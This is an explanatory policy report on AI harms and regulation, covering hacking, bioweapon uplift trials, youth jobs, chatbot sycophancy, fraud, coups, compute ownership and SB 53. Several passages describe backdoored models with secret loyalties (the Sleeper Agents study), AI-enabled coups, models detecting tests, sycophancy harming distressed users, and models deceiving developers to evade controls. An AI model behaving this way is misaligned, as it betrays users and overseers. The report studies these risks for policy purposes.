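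Hacking is already a crime almost everywhere, but criminal law deals with the attacker, usually after the attack, and many attackers live in countries that won't extradite them. It generally puts few limits on the company whose model the attacker used. No law required Anthropic to restrict Mythos Preview, and another developer could have released a similar model to everyone.

Restricting the best models also helps only for a limited time. AISI found that two recent open-weight models were about as good at hacking as closed models released four to seven months earlier. With the same lag, open-weight models would match Mythos Preview between August and November 2026, though they may take longer because Mythos Preview was so far ahead of the trend.

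Defenders can use the same models to find and repair flaws, and in the long run AI might help them more than it helps attackers. A large software company can repair its own product in days, but many customers are slow to install the repair. This is why advocates who worry about hacking care so much about who gets access to a new model first.

### Biological weapons

Someone who wants to make a biological weapon has to know what to do, obtain the materials, carry out delicate laboratory work and then release the weapon. AI already helps considerably with the knowledge. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) compared two groups of people with little biology experience, one with access to AI and the other with only the internet. On computer-based tasks relevant to biological security, those with AI were 4.16 times as accurate. They also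 beat experts without AI on three of the four tests that allowed a comparison. Nearly 90% reported little difficulty getting sensitive information despite the models' safeguards.

In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) gave 153 novices eight weeks in a laboratory to attempt harmless tasks that resemble the steps in making a virus. Four of the 77 participants with AI (5.2%) completed the main sequence, compared with five of the 76 who had only the internet (6.6%). The participants with AI got further in most of the individual steps, but the models often gave them wrong information. Both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource.

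Only nine people finished, so the trial could easily have missed a real effect. Its data are consistent with AI cutting the success rate by three-quarters, multiplying it by 2.6, or anything in between. More worryingly, AISI's own laboratory research found that non-experts with AI were almost five times as likely as those with only the internet to write feasible plans for recreating a virus, according to Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds*.

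These findings fit together if AI improves people's knowledge of what to do more than their hands-on skill, which is how *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) interprets much of the evidence. The review adds that people with some university training in biology may gain more than complete novices, because they ask better questions and notice bad answers. If so, trials on novices leave out the people who gain more from AI.

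Anthropic asked biologists with doctoral-level training to use Mythos Preview to write a full plan for recreating a difficult virus. Graders checked each plan for 18 errors, any one of which would have made it fail. Plans written with Mythos Preview had an average of 4.3 of these errors, compared with 6.6 for Claude Opus 4.6, an earlier model. Nobody wrote a complete plan. The company concluded that the model would be of limited use to a group that couldn't already develop a new kind of weapon.

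Anthropic judged that the successor model, Mythos 5, still fell short of the company's threshold for novel weapons, but called this "a much less clear judgment" than for earlier models. It also thought that Mythos 5 without its safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers. *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, which was written outside Anthropic, asked the company for new tests and independent assessments of the risk.

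Recent results are mixed. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a trial in which the developer gave novices five hours to plan the reconstruction of a dangerous virus with either its own Beam model or Moonshot's Kimi K3. The report concluded that neither model gave material help. The trial was very small, with one extreme result and no laboratory work, so it can't rule out much.

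On this evidence, a novice with a chatbot is still unlikely to make a working biological weapon. Advocates worry anyway because the possible harm is so large. To illustrate with invented figures, suppose the yearly chance of an engineered pandemic that kills ten million people is 1 in 1,000, and AI doubles it. The expected toll rises by 10,000 deaths a year, even though the pandemic remains very unlikely. None of the trials so far could rule out a doubling.

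The 1972 Biological Weapons Convention bans these weapons, and many countries punish individuals who make them. A ban does little to deter someone who expects to die in the attack, or a government that is already breaking it. In The New York Times' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons* (2026), former US defence official Weber said that only trusted researchers should have access to AI with this level of biological ability. He pointed to weapons programmes in Russia, China and North Korea.

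For now, the main barrier on closed models is a set of filters that companies run voluntarily. Filters can't protect open-weight models, but developers can leave dangerous material out of the training data, as Moonshot did with hacking material. AISI found in October 2026 that this works well for models that design proteins, but that further training may undo it.

### Young workers and the first rung

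Job losses are a different sort of problem because they don't require anyone to misuse AI. A company might buy software that does its junior staff's work, then hire fewer juniors. The best-known evidence comes from *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026), which studied records from the American payroll company ADP covering between 3.5 and 5 million workers a month. It found that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI was 19% lower than if it had kept pace with that of their peers in less exposed occupations.

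Between November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and June 2026, employment of these young people fell by about 11% in the more exposed occupations and grew by about 10% in the rest. If both started at 100, they would now be at 89 and 110, and 89 is 19% less than 110. The 19% figure therefore doesn't mean that 19% of these young people lost their jobs, and most of the adjustment came from employers hiring fewer of them rather than dismissing them. Older workers in the same occupations had no comparable gap, and total employment in the sample grew by about 6%.

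The gap has widened from 15% in July 2025. The losses are concentrated in jobs where people use AI to replace tasks, while employment is flat or rising in jobs where they use it to assist workers. SIEPR, Stanford's institute for economic policy research, notes that other researchers have found similar effects on the hiring of young workers in the United States and Britain.

Research from France and Canada is less alarming. The Banque de France's *Generative AI: the first changes in the labour market are affecting young people* (2026) found that permanent hiring of young people had fallen more in occupations exposed to AI since late 2022, but found no discernible fall in the total number employed. Statistics Canada found no broad evidence that AI had substantially cut hiring. Hiring of young Canadians also fell in jobs with little exposure to AI, according to Head Topics' *StatCan study finds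 little evidence AI is driving youth hiring decline* (2026).

The French result may be an early sign of the same thing. If a company with 1,000 employees normally hires 100 people a year and cuts its hiring by a fifth, it is only 2% smaller after a year, so the change shows up in hiring figures long before it shows up in headcount. But hiring figures can be misleading, because an employer might be replacing permanent contracts with temporary ones.

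The Canadian result is a reason for caution about blaming AI for a fall in hiring. When hiring falls in both exposed and unexposed jobs, the most likely cause is something that affects all young workers, such as a weak economy. Brynjolfsson's team controlled for such causes by comparing the two groups of occupations. Their comparison can't control for anything that affected exposed occupations in particular, such as excessive hiring during the pandemic.

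Brynjolfsson and colleagues tested several such explanations. The gap persists when they exclude technology firms and computer jobs, and when they account for interest rates and remote work. It shrinks when they account for education, and it is smaller in national surveys than in ADP's records, which overrepresent large firms and exposed occupations. They don't claim that AI caused the gap, but it probably caused some of it, since it is hard to see why other forces would leave older workers in the same jobs unaffected and have the largest effect where AI replaces tasks.

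The payroll data do not yet show job losses on the scale that some people in the industry have predicted. Amodei said in May 2025 that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level office jobs within one to five years and push unemployment to 10–20%. The five years end in 2030, so he could still be right.

A smaller decline could still do lasting damage. A law firm that stops hiring trainees saves their salaries and plans to recruit experienced lawyers trained by other firms later. If every firm does this, the profession will be short of experienced people in ten years. This is an externality like those advocates see in safety, but it harms future employers as well as the young people who couldn't enter the profession.

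Employment law mostly protects people who already have jobs. In the United States, large employers must give 60 days' notice of a mass layoff, but they don't have to tell anyone when they decide not to open a position. A safety test wouldn't help either, because the software is working as intended. The usual proposals are taxes, retraining and income support, and a government could adopt all of them without regulating AI models.

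### Chatbots and people in distress

People tend to approve of being agreed with, so a chatbot trained on its users' approval can learn to flatter them, a fault researchers call sycophancy. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, because the update had made the model excessively flattering. The company said it had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which weakened the signal that had kept flattery in check. Most people find sycophancy irritating, but someone who is suicidal or losing touch with reality may badly need a listener who disagrees.

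Cheng and colleagues, in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), found that 11 leading models endorsed users' actions about 50% more often than people did. In their experiments, participants who discussed a personal conflict with a flattering model became less willing to repair the relationship and more convinced that they were right. They also rated its answers as better and trusted it more. This counts against Zuckerberg's argument that customers will punish companies for misaligned products, because here the customers prefer the version that harms them.

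OpenAI estimates that in a given week, about 0.07% of ChatGPT users show possible signs of psychosis or mania, about 0.15% have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, and another 0.15% show signs of relying on the chatbot emotionally in place of other people, according to The Star's *How OpenAI is making ChatGPT safer space for mental health conversations* (2025). ChatGPT has 800 million weekly users, so these rates amount to about 560,000 people with possible signs of psychosis or mania and 1.2 million with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, according to the Australian Psychological Society's *ChatGPT sees one million users in mental distress*.

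These figures don't measure how many people ChatGPT harmed. About 5% of American adults seriously consider suicide in any year, so a product with hundreds of millions of users will have many who are suicidal, whatever it does. Talking to ChatGPT may have helped some of them. But much depends on how it responds, because even if it responded well to 99% of those 1.2 million people, it would fail 12,000 every week.

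Several families say that AI chatbots harmed their children. The mother of a 14-year-old boy in Florida sued Character.AI, which makes chatbots that play characters, after his suicide in 2024. The parents of a 16-year-old in California sued OpenAI in August 2025, alleging that ChatGPT had guided their son towards suicide. OpenAI denies responsibility. That month, in *Helping people when they need it most*, it acknowledged that its systems had at times not behaved as intended in sensitive situations, and it listed safeguards in long conversations among the things to improve. Character.AI and Google, which was also a defendant, agreed to settle the Florida case in January 2026, so there was no verdict on whether the chatbot was to blame.

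Controlled studies could separate cause from coincidence, but there are few, and their results conflict. In a four-week experiment with 981 people, researchers from MIT and OpenAI found in 2025 that those who used ChatGPT most were also lonelier and more dependent on it. The researchers randomly assigned the kind of conversation but not the amount of use, so lonely people may simply have talked to it more. Dartmouth researchers tested Therabot, a chatbot designed for therapy, on 210 adults with mental health problems, while staff monitored the conversations. After four weeks, symptoms of depression had fallen by about half on average among those who had access, much more than among those still waiting for it.

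The contrast suggests that design matters a great deal, and OpenAI's tests support this. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* compares the August and October 2025 versions of one model on difficult conversations. The score for handling mental health rose from 0.273 to 0.926, and the score for emotional reliance rose from 0.507 to 0.976, where 1 is perfect. OpenAI wrote the tests, and the scores don't describe ordinary conversations. Even so, OpenAI was able to fix most of the fault within about seven weeks without waiting for a more advanced model, though millions of people were using the August version in the meantime.

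Raicu recounts in *About Chatbot Psychosis* that the day after OpenAI announced these improvements, the New York Times published an opinion article by Steven Adler, who had led safety research projects at the company until late 2024. Adler argued that the public deserved proof and not just the company's word.

Existing law deals poorly with this harm. A company that sells a device to treat depression in the United States generally needs the regulator's approval, but a general chatbot is sold without medical claims, so it can have the same conversations without approval. Families can sue, but they have to prove that the chatbot caused a death that usually had several causes, and courts are still deciding whether a chatbot's words count as a product or as speech. Legislators have started to respond. A California law in force since January 2026 requires companies that offer companion chatbots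 to have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts.

### Fraud, and doubt about what is real

In early 2024, an employee of the engineering firm Arup in Hong Kong joined a video call with what seemed to be his chief financial officer and several colleagues. All of them were deepfakes, realistic AI imitations of real people. He transferred about $25 million to the fraudsters.

Cheap thefts probably matter more than elaborate ones like these. For *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns*, Heiding and colleagues (2024) sent deceptive emails to 101 people. When AI had researched and written the emails for each recipient, 54% clicked on the link, the same rate as for emails by human experts, compared with 12% for ordinary junk mail. Fraudsters used to save this kind of effort for rich targets because an expert's time is expensive,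 but with AI they can target everyone this way.

People can't reliably protect themselves from deepfakes by looking closely. Diel and colleagues (2024) combined the results of 56 papers in *Human Performance in Detecting Deepfakes* and found that people identified fakes correctly about 55.5% of the time, hardly better than chance.

The total damage is much harder to establish, and any precise figure for AI fraud worldwide is a guess. Americans reported $16.6 billion in losses to the FBI's internet crime centre in 2024, a third more than the year before, but that figure covers every kind of online crime and doesn't separate the cases that involved AI. Victims often can't tell whether a message or a voice came from a machine, and many never report the crime. Anthropic says the misuse it has disrupted includes scams and fraud, but those cases don't show the total either.

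False information also does harm by making people doubt true information. A politician caught on a recording can now say that it is fake. In *The Liar's Dividend*, Schiff, Schiff and Bueno report experiments on this with more than 15,000 American adults. Politicians who falsely dismissed a real scandal as misinformation won back some support when people had read about the scandal, but not when they had seen it on video. The researchers gathered their data before convincing fake video was easy to make, so such denials may now work against video too.

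Fraud is illegal whatever tools the criminal uses, but the law is hard to enforce because the offender is often abroad and unidentified. More recent laws place duties on companies that the authorities can reach. Since 2024, British banks have had to refund most victims tricked into making a payment, up to £85,000, which gives the banks a reason to stop suspicious transfers. The US Take It Down Act of 2025 makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including AI fakes, and requires websites to remove them within 48 hours of a complaint. Neither law puts any duty on the developer whose model produced the fake voice or picture, which advocates of AI regulation see as a gap in the law.

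### Better models or worse products?

If every developer stopped improving its models tomorrow but kept selling them, the danger from hacking would level off once open-weight models had caught up and defenders had fixed the flaws that today's models can find. The danger from biological weapons would also stop growing, apart from what people learned through practice. Sycophantic chatbots would keep harming people, because sycophancy comes from what companies train for, not from how clever the model is.

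In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg and colleagues (2025) tested 19 models on nearly 77,000 people in Britain. They found that how developers tuned and instructed a model affected its political persuasiveness more than its size did. The methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate.

Fraud and job losses belong partly in each group. Cloned voices are already good enough to deceive most people, so a better model would add little there, but a more capable agent could run a whole scam from the first message to the bank transfer. More capable AI can also do more of a junior employee's work. Employers can choose whether to use it to replace that employee or to help her, and Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that employment differed between the two uses.

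Harms that grow with a model's capability call for a rule about the model itself, which the few companies at the frontier would have to meet before release. When the harm comes from a product's design, the rule should be closer to consumer protection and cover anyone who runs such a product. Separate rules are needed because a two-year-old model inside a companion app for lonely teenagers would pass a test for help with biological weapons, and a rule about companion apps wouldn't cover a hacking model that anyone can download.

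The two kinds of harm overlap somewhat, since filters against misuse are also a design choice, and Zhang's participants mostly got past them. But they also differ in how easily a company can correct a mistake. OpenAI withdrew the flattering version of GPT-4o within days of releasing it. If it had published the weights of a model that could help make a biological weapon, it could not have gotten them back.

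## How could AI concentrate power in a few hands?

Many safety advocates worry that presidents, generals and chief executives, as well as criminals, could misuse an obedient AI system. Such leaders could use one to gain power that nobody can take back. Until now, no ruler or company owner has been able to act alone. A ruler needs soldiers to follow orders, officials to run the ministries and workers to pay taxes, and any of them can refuse, strike or leave. If AI could do their jobs, whoever controlled it would need far fewer people to cooperate.

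Three works from 2025 develop this idea differently. In an AI-enabled coup, a small group seizes the government using AI systems loyal to it. In gradual disempowerment, governments, companies and cultures no longer depend on people and so stop serving them, without any plot or AI rebellion. Under the intelligence curse, people still run the state, but they live off AI revenue and neglect their citizens, much as the rulers of some oil-rich countries do with oil revenue. A coup would be illegal and could be over in days, while the other two could take decades without anyone committing a crime.

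### A coup with fewer accomplices

Coups often fail because people won't cooperate. When right-wing troops took over Berlin in March 1920 and declared Wolfgang Kapp chancellor, civil servants ignored him, workers held a general strike, and he gave up within days. In December 2024, President Yoon Suk Yeol of South Korea declared martial law and sent soldiers to parliament. Many of the soldiers held back, lawmakers voted within hours to end martial law, and the Constitutional Court later removed Yoon from office.

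A plotter who needs fewer people has fewer chances to be betrayed. Suppose a coup needs 50 people in key positions, each with a 10% chance of refusing. The chance that all 50 go along is about 0.5%. If AI does 45 of their jobs, the chance that the other five all go along is about 59%. The real odds would differ because officers watch what their colleagues do, so their refusals aren't independent, and because a coup can survive a few refusals.

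In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar describe three ways AI could help someone stage a coup. A head of state could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that obey him personally, even when his orders are illegal. Someone inside an AI company could give its models a secret loyalty, so that they behave normally for every customer, including the army, until that person needs them for a coup. Or a few people in a company or government could keep the most capable AI to themselves and use it to plan, hack and design weapons faster than anyone else could respond. The plotters wouldn't have to automate a whole army, because coups have succeeded with a few battalions when other forces didn't intervene.

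Some evidence suggests that secret loyalties are technically possible. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Evan Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert flaws when it gave 2024. Standard safety training didn't remove this behavior. Training a model to stay loyal to a person through a long and confusing plot would be much harder than training it to react to a date. But if AI systems come to do most of the work of building their successors, a model with a secret loyalty could pass it on to them.

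Replacing soldiers is further off. Armies use huge numbers of drones, but people still maintain them, load them and choose most of their targets, so anyone plotting to seize power today would need many people's help. Exclusive access to powerful AI is a nearer risk. When Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview to selected partners, a few organisations gained a hacking ability that nobody else had. The decision was reasonable, but it shows how a precaution against misuse can concentrate power.

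Competition, the usual reply to this concern, makes a lasting monopoly unlikely but does less to prevent a coup. Several companies are within months of one another, and open-weight models aren't far behind, so no group could expect to keep the best AI to itself for long. But a group with a four-month lead could finish a coup in a week. Free models wouldn't make a government and its opponents equal either, because a government with 100,000 AI chips can run far more copies of the same model than opponents with 100.

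A more promising defence is to build AI that refuses unlawful orders. Human soldiers have carried out many such orders, and a well-trained system might be more reliable at refusing them. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei worries about a drone army that would obey orders professional soldiers might reject, and he wants courts and legislatures as well as commanders to oversee autonomous weapons. But somebody has to check that the training stays in place, and a head of state or company insider may be able to change it.

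The plotter would also take a serious risk. Someone who replaces his human accomplices with AI has nobody to help him if the AI stops obeying. A coup of this kind could therefore end with everyone, including the plotter, losing control of the AI.

### Losing influence by degrees

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) starts from the fact that governments and markets serve people fairly well. People steer them deliberately by voting, striking and choosing what to buy, but governments and companies also depend on people. A government that ruins its citizens has nobody to tax, and soldiers may refuse to fire on a crowd that includes their relatives. Kulveit and colleagues think this dependence may matter even more than elections, and that it is easy to overlook because every society has had it.

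A series of sensible choices to use AI could weaken this dependence. A company that lets AI pick its suppliers and investments can decide faster than rivals that wait for a committee, so they copy it or lose business. Students stop training for jobs they expect AI to take, which leaves employers with fewer skilled people and one more reason to use AI. Governments automate their armies and ministries because other governments are doing so. All of this could happen even if every AI system does what its owner asks, so solving alignment wouldn't prevent it.

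People might lose economic influence even as they get richer. Workers have received about 60% of American economic output for over a century, according to Kulveit and colleagues. Suppose the economy grows tenfold, from 100 to 1,000, while the workers' share falls to 10%. Their total income would rise from 60 to 100, but businesses would gain much more by serving whoever controls the other 900. Kulveit and colleagues call this relative disempowerment. Absolute disempowerment would be worse. AI-run businesses would outbid people for land, energy and raw materials, and people would struggle to afford necessities even as the economy boomed.

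Kulveit and colleagues warn that the obvious remedy, taxing AI profits to pay everyone an income, would leave citizens dependent on a state that no longer needed them. They also worry about asking the state to protect culture from AI, because a government that decides what AI may tell its citizens gains power over what they believe. They still think culture needs some protection, because AI systems could keep spreading an ideology that would once have died out as it ruined its followers.

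Pensioners are a good counterexample to the theory that people lose their political influence when the economy stops needing them. They do little paid work and receive large sums from the state, yet politicians in most democracies are afraid to cut their pensions. Pensioners have votes, and a vote counts the same whether or not the voter is productive. This suggests that people could keep their influence long after their work stopped being needed.

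Democracies' support for pensioners is only partly reassuring, because workers also have reasons to defend pensions. They have retired relatives and expect to retire one day. No democracy has yet had a majority whose work nobody needed. Elections also decide who governs only as long as officials and soldiers respect the result, and AI could replace those officials and soldiers.

Another possible answer is to spread ownership more widely. In the example above, falling wages would matter much less if ordinary households owned the companies that earned the other 900. The richest tenth of American households hold close to nine-tenths of the shares that households own, so ownership would have to spread a great deal. Amodei has suggested universal capital accounts, which could give everyone a stake. Shares bring income and a vote at company meetings, but shareholders depend on courts to enforce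 those rights. An owner who can't understand what her AI-run company is doing may also have little control over it.

*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises this scenario and a similar one for assuming that technological progress will continue without interruption. The objection is fair, because a war, a chip shortage or a political backlash could stop AI development well before AI outperformed people at nearly everything. People would then keep much of their bargaining power. But a pause would end the danger only if it lasted, and companies could still replace people with existing AI.

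Gradual disempowerment is the hardest of the three ideas to test, since its early stages would look like ordinary economic growth. By some measures, workers' share of American income has fallen since about 2000, long before today's AI. Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking AI's share of economic output, the proportion of major corporate decisions that AI makes, and how complex laws are becoming. They admit that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping the process. Rules that keep people in charge would cost money, so companies would look for ways around them, and a country that adopted them alone could fall behind.

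### What oil states suggest

In *The Intelligence Curse*, Drago and Laine (2025) expect some people to stay at the top and do very well. But they argue that governments and companies invest in everyone else partly because the investment pays, and would have less reason to do so if AI earned the money.

Suppose, using invented figures, that a state spends $150,000 on a girl's education and she later pays $400,000 more in tax because of it. Even a ruler who cares nothing about her has a reason to fund the school. If AI pushes wages down so far that her education adds only $50,000 in tax, the state loses $100,000 on her schooling, and that ruler closes the school. A job that only humans can do wouldn't necessarily protect her income, because even if parents always want human teachers, somebody still has to pay them.

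Political scientists have studied something similar in rentier states, which get most of their income from a resource such as oil instead of from taxing their people. Drago and Laine cite Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog's comparison of Oman and Equatorial Guinea. Both countries earned slightly more than $8,000 a person from natural resources between 1995 and 2014, and autocrats had ruled both since the 1970s. From 1971 to 2010, deaths of young children per 1,000 births fell from 159 to 9 in Oman, but only from 263 to 109 in Equatorial Guinea.

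Resource wealth doesn't always lead governments to neglect their people, even in autocracies. Eibl and Hertog argue that rulers build welfare states when they fear a revolt, and Oman's sultan faced an armed rebellion when he came to power. Drago and Laine doubt that the threat of revolt would have this effect once states have advanced AI. A ruler who could detect every conspiracy and send drones after rebels would have little to fear, and one who did make concessions could return to repression later.

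Norway is a better model. It has saved more than $300,000 per person from its oil, and its citizens are among the richest and happiest in the world. It was already a stable democracy with honest officials when it found the oil. Drago and Laine also cite Masi and Ricciuti, who found in 2019 that most countries became less democratic after discovering oil, but that fairly democratic countries did not.

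Some scholars doubt that the resource curse exists. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo, in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011), followed countries over long periods and found that relying more on oil and minerals didn't generally make them less democratic. Bad government may instead cause dependence on oil, by keeping poor countries from developing other industries.

Drago and Laine propose a warning sign that anyone can check. They say the curse will be taking hold when public finances look more like those of Norway, Saudi Arabia or the Democratic Republic of the Congo. In 2022, the average rich country got 11.5% of its tax revenue from company profits. Norway gets about 30% of its state revenue from oil, Saudi Arabia gets 75% from oil, and Congo gets about a third from mining. But Norway and Congo have opposite outcomes with nearly the same share, so whether citizens can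 remove their government is apparently a better guide to the outcome than where its money comes from.

Taxation is therefore a stronger answer in a democracy than Drago and Laine's theory implies. Alaska abolished its personal income tax in 1980 and has paid residents a yearly dividend from its oil fund since 1982. Its politicians keep paying the dividend because Alaskans vote. Drago and Laine object that a state which taxes AI heavily to support its people could fall behind a state that doesn't. That is possible, but rich countries have competed for decades to offer companies lower taxes and have kept their pensions and schools.

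The evidence from oil supports a narrower claim than the name "intelligence curse" suggests. Citizens of established democracies have a good chance of sharing in AI revenue if they can still hold their governments to account when it arrives. People in autocracies and weak democracies are at greater risk because their bargaining power depends more on their work and their ability to revolt.

### Who owns the AI industry now

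All three arguments concern a future in which AI can do most jobs. But who would control that AI depends partly on today's industry, in which a few companies already own most of the computing power. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, Epoch AI estimates. Google leads with about 25% of what manufacturers have sold since 2022, according to Epoch AI's *Who owns the world's compute?* Chinese companies own just over 5%, Epoch AI found. That is lower than China's share in the United Nations panel's figures, which covered only the largest known clusters.

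The developers people worry about most own very little of this equipment. OpenAI rents mainly from Microsoft, Oracle and the cloud company CoreWeave, and Anthropic from Google and Amazon. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used 10–15% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and the laboratories inside Google and Meta together probably used less than half. This is good evidence that no single laboratory is close to dominating AI, although the leading laboratories' share is rising.

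OpenAI and Anthropic took 43% of the world's venture funding in the first half of 2026, according to Huxiu's *2026年前三季度全球初创融资达6790亿美元，美国风投资金转向AI算力与国防产能* (2026), a Chinese business analysis. The worldwide total was $510 billion, according to Riley's *Global venture funding hits record $510B in first half* (2026), so the two companies received about $219 billion. Money spread more widely in the third quarter, when a record 27 funding rounds reached $1 billion or more. AI still took almost two-thirds of all venture funding that quarter, but the money went to newer companies as well as a few big names, according to International Business Times' *AI is Taking Almost Two Thirds of All Venture Funding* (2026).

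New investment makes it easier to challenge the leaders, but the challengers aren't always independent. Huxiu reports that cloud companies use their investments to tie AI developers to long contracts, and that Nvidia put more than $40 billion into AI companies in the first four months of 2026. Counting companies overstates competition when a developer's cloud provider is also its shareholder and competitor, as Google is to Anthropic.

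Google reported 650 million monthly users for its Gemini app in October 2025, and OpenAI has reported 800 million weekly users for ChatGPT. Either company can reach more people than any newspaper ever has, and Hackenburg's experiments suggest that either could make its chatbot more persuasive by retuning it. There are no good figures for each company's share of users, because companies count users differently and many people use several chatbots.

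Amodei raised this danger in his January essay, *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026). After warning about authoritarian governments, he wrote, "I think the next tier of risk is actually AI companies themselves". Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) quotes his reasons, which include the companies' data centres, expertise and daily contact with tens or hundreds of millions of users. He wrote that the companies could even use their products to brainwash those users. He offered no evidence that any company was doing so, but it is unusual for a chief executive to say that his own industry deserves this much scrutiny.

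In his later policy essay, Amodei mentions the East India Company, a British trading firm that took on the powers of a state. By the early 1800s it had an army of roughly 260,000, about twice the size of Britain's. Parliament first passed a law to restrain it in 1773 but didn't end its rule in India until 1858, after a rebellion that began among the company's own soldiers. That rebellion wouldn't have happened if the company's army had been automated.

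Yejin Choi, a computer scientist at Stanford, told the UN Security Council in September 2025 that having a handful of companies build the most advanced AI models narrows "who gets to shape it". The American delegate replied that too much regulation encourages centralisation, according to the United Nations' *‘Innovation Must Serve Humanity — Not Undermine It’, Cautions Secretary-General*.

### Anthropic against the Pentagon

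Anthropic and the Pentagon have gone to court in a dispute over who sets limits on powerful AI. Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025. It later sought assurances that the military wouldn't use Claude for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans, while the Pentagon wanted to use it for all lawful purposes. After talks failed, the Pentagon declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk, which restricts the use of Claude by the military and by contractors on Pentagon work. Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026) describes this history.

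The government has a serious argument. Voters can remove a president but not Anthropic's chief executive, and a company that can veto military decisions has a kind of power that worries many advocates. An army also needs to know that its tools will work in a war. The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), reports that the court's majority accepted that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk.

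But "all lawful purposes" allows more than it seems to, because legislators wrote much of the law before AI could do this work. Amodei points out that the American government can legally buy data people have shared with private companies. Officials could never read all of it, but AI could use it to work out intimate details about every citizen. When a surveillance programme needed thousands of analysts, some could object. If AI replaces the analysts, the developer may be one of the few parties left that can refuse.

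A company's refusal is weak protection, because the Pentagon can buy from a developer with fewer objections. Although competition makes it harder for one company to dominate the state, it also makes it harder for a company to refuse the state's demands. Refusal would be much more effective if every developer had to refuse, which would require a law.

Anthropic challenged the government in two courts because the Pentagon had relied on two laws. In August 2026, a federal judge in San Francisco found one of the designations unlawful. On 25 September, a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one. The majority found "ample support" for the Pentagon's decision, according to *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (Stanciuc, 2026).

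On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026), the petition argues that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, even without evidence of hostility or bad motives. Anthropic also says the secretary did not provide the notice and chance to respond that Congress required.

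The full court had not announced a decision by 20 November. That day, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that it would probably take the case, noting that it has reversed rulings in the executive's favour in three major cases since 2018. A win for Anthropic would limit how the Pentagon can punish a supplier that refuses its terms. It wouldn't stop the Pentagon from using another company's AI for surveillance or autonomous weapons, because the case is about what the secretary may do to a contractor, and only Congress can write general limits on how the military uses AI.

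## What rules do advocates propose, and what would each one do?

Safety advocates' proposals range from making companies publish their safety tests to banning the most advanced AI. Three American states and the European Union have made some of the milder ones law. None of those laws requires companies to get permission before training or releasing a model, which is the step many advocates care about most.

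### The plan that 25 scientists published in 2024

Bengio, Hinton and colleagues (2023) set out the fullest early version of the programme in *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress*, which *Science* published in May 2024. The 25 people who wrote it included Stuart Russell, the psychologist Daniel Kahneman and several prominent Chinese researchers. They wanted governments to track what companies were building, give outside auditors deep access, and hold developers liable for harm they could have foreseen. Developers would have to show that their plans kept risks within acceptable limits. Governments should be ready to license or halt the development of exceptionally capable systems.

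The group didn't know how fast AI would improve, so it proposed rules that tighten automatically when AI reaches set levels of ability and relax if progress slows. For example, a model that can only summarise documents might just need to be registered, while one that can break into a well-defended network might need strict security and a licence. People who expect AI to stall can support such a law because they expect the strict rules never to apply.

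These triggers resemble the if-then commitments in companies' safety frameworks, except that the company couldn't rewrite them. But a regulator needs a reliable test for each level, and models can increasingly detect when they are being tested. Existing laws mostly avoid this problem by setting thresholds for the computing power used in training, which is easier to measure. These thresholds go out of date as training methods improve. Bengio and colleagues estimate that the methods become 2.5 times as efficient each year. At that rate, after two and a half years a developer would need only about a tenth of the computing power to build an equally capable model, which could then fall below the threshold.

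### Making companies disclose

Disclosure rules are meant to help outsiders tell a careful company from a careless one. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), known as SB 53, has been in force since January 2026. It covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations, roughly what 30,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips can do in three months. Its full requirements apply to developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue.

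Such a company must publish a safety framework and follow it. When it releases a new model, it must also publish a summary of its risk assessments and their results. It must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary, normally every three months, of any assessment of catastrophic risk from models it uses internally. It has 15 days to report a "critical safety incident", or 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger. The state's attorney general can sue for up to $1 million per violation.

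SB 53 makes companies keep their promises but doesn't set a minimum for what they promise. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee called the bill "very light-touch" and much narrower than SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024. A company whose framework says it "may consider" a pause can comply without pausing. It can also weaken its framework if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days, so the law wouldn't stop it from dropping a promise to pause, as Anthropic did in February.

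The definition of an incident is narrow too. It covers four things:

- theft of or tampering with a model's weights that leads to death or injury
- harm from a catastrophic risk, which the law defines as a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident
- loss of control that causes death or injury
- a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, in a way that shows materially greater catastrophic risk and outside a test designed to elicit such behaviour

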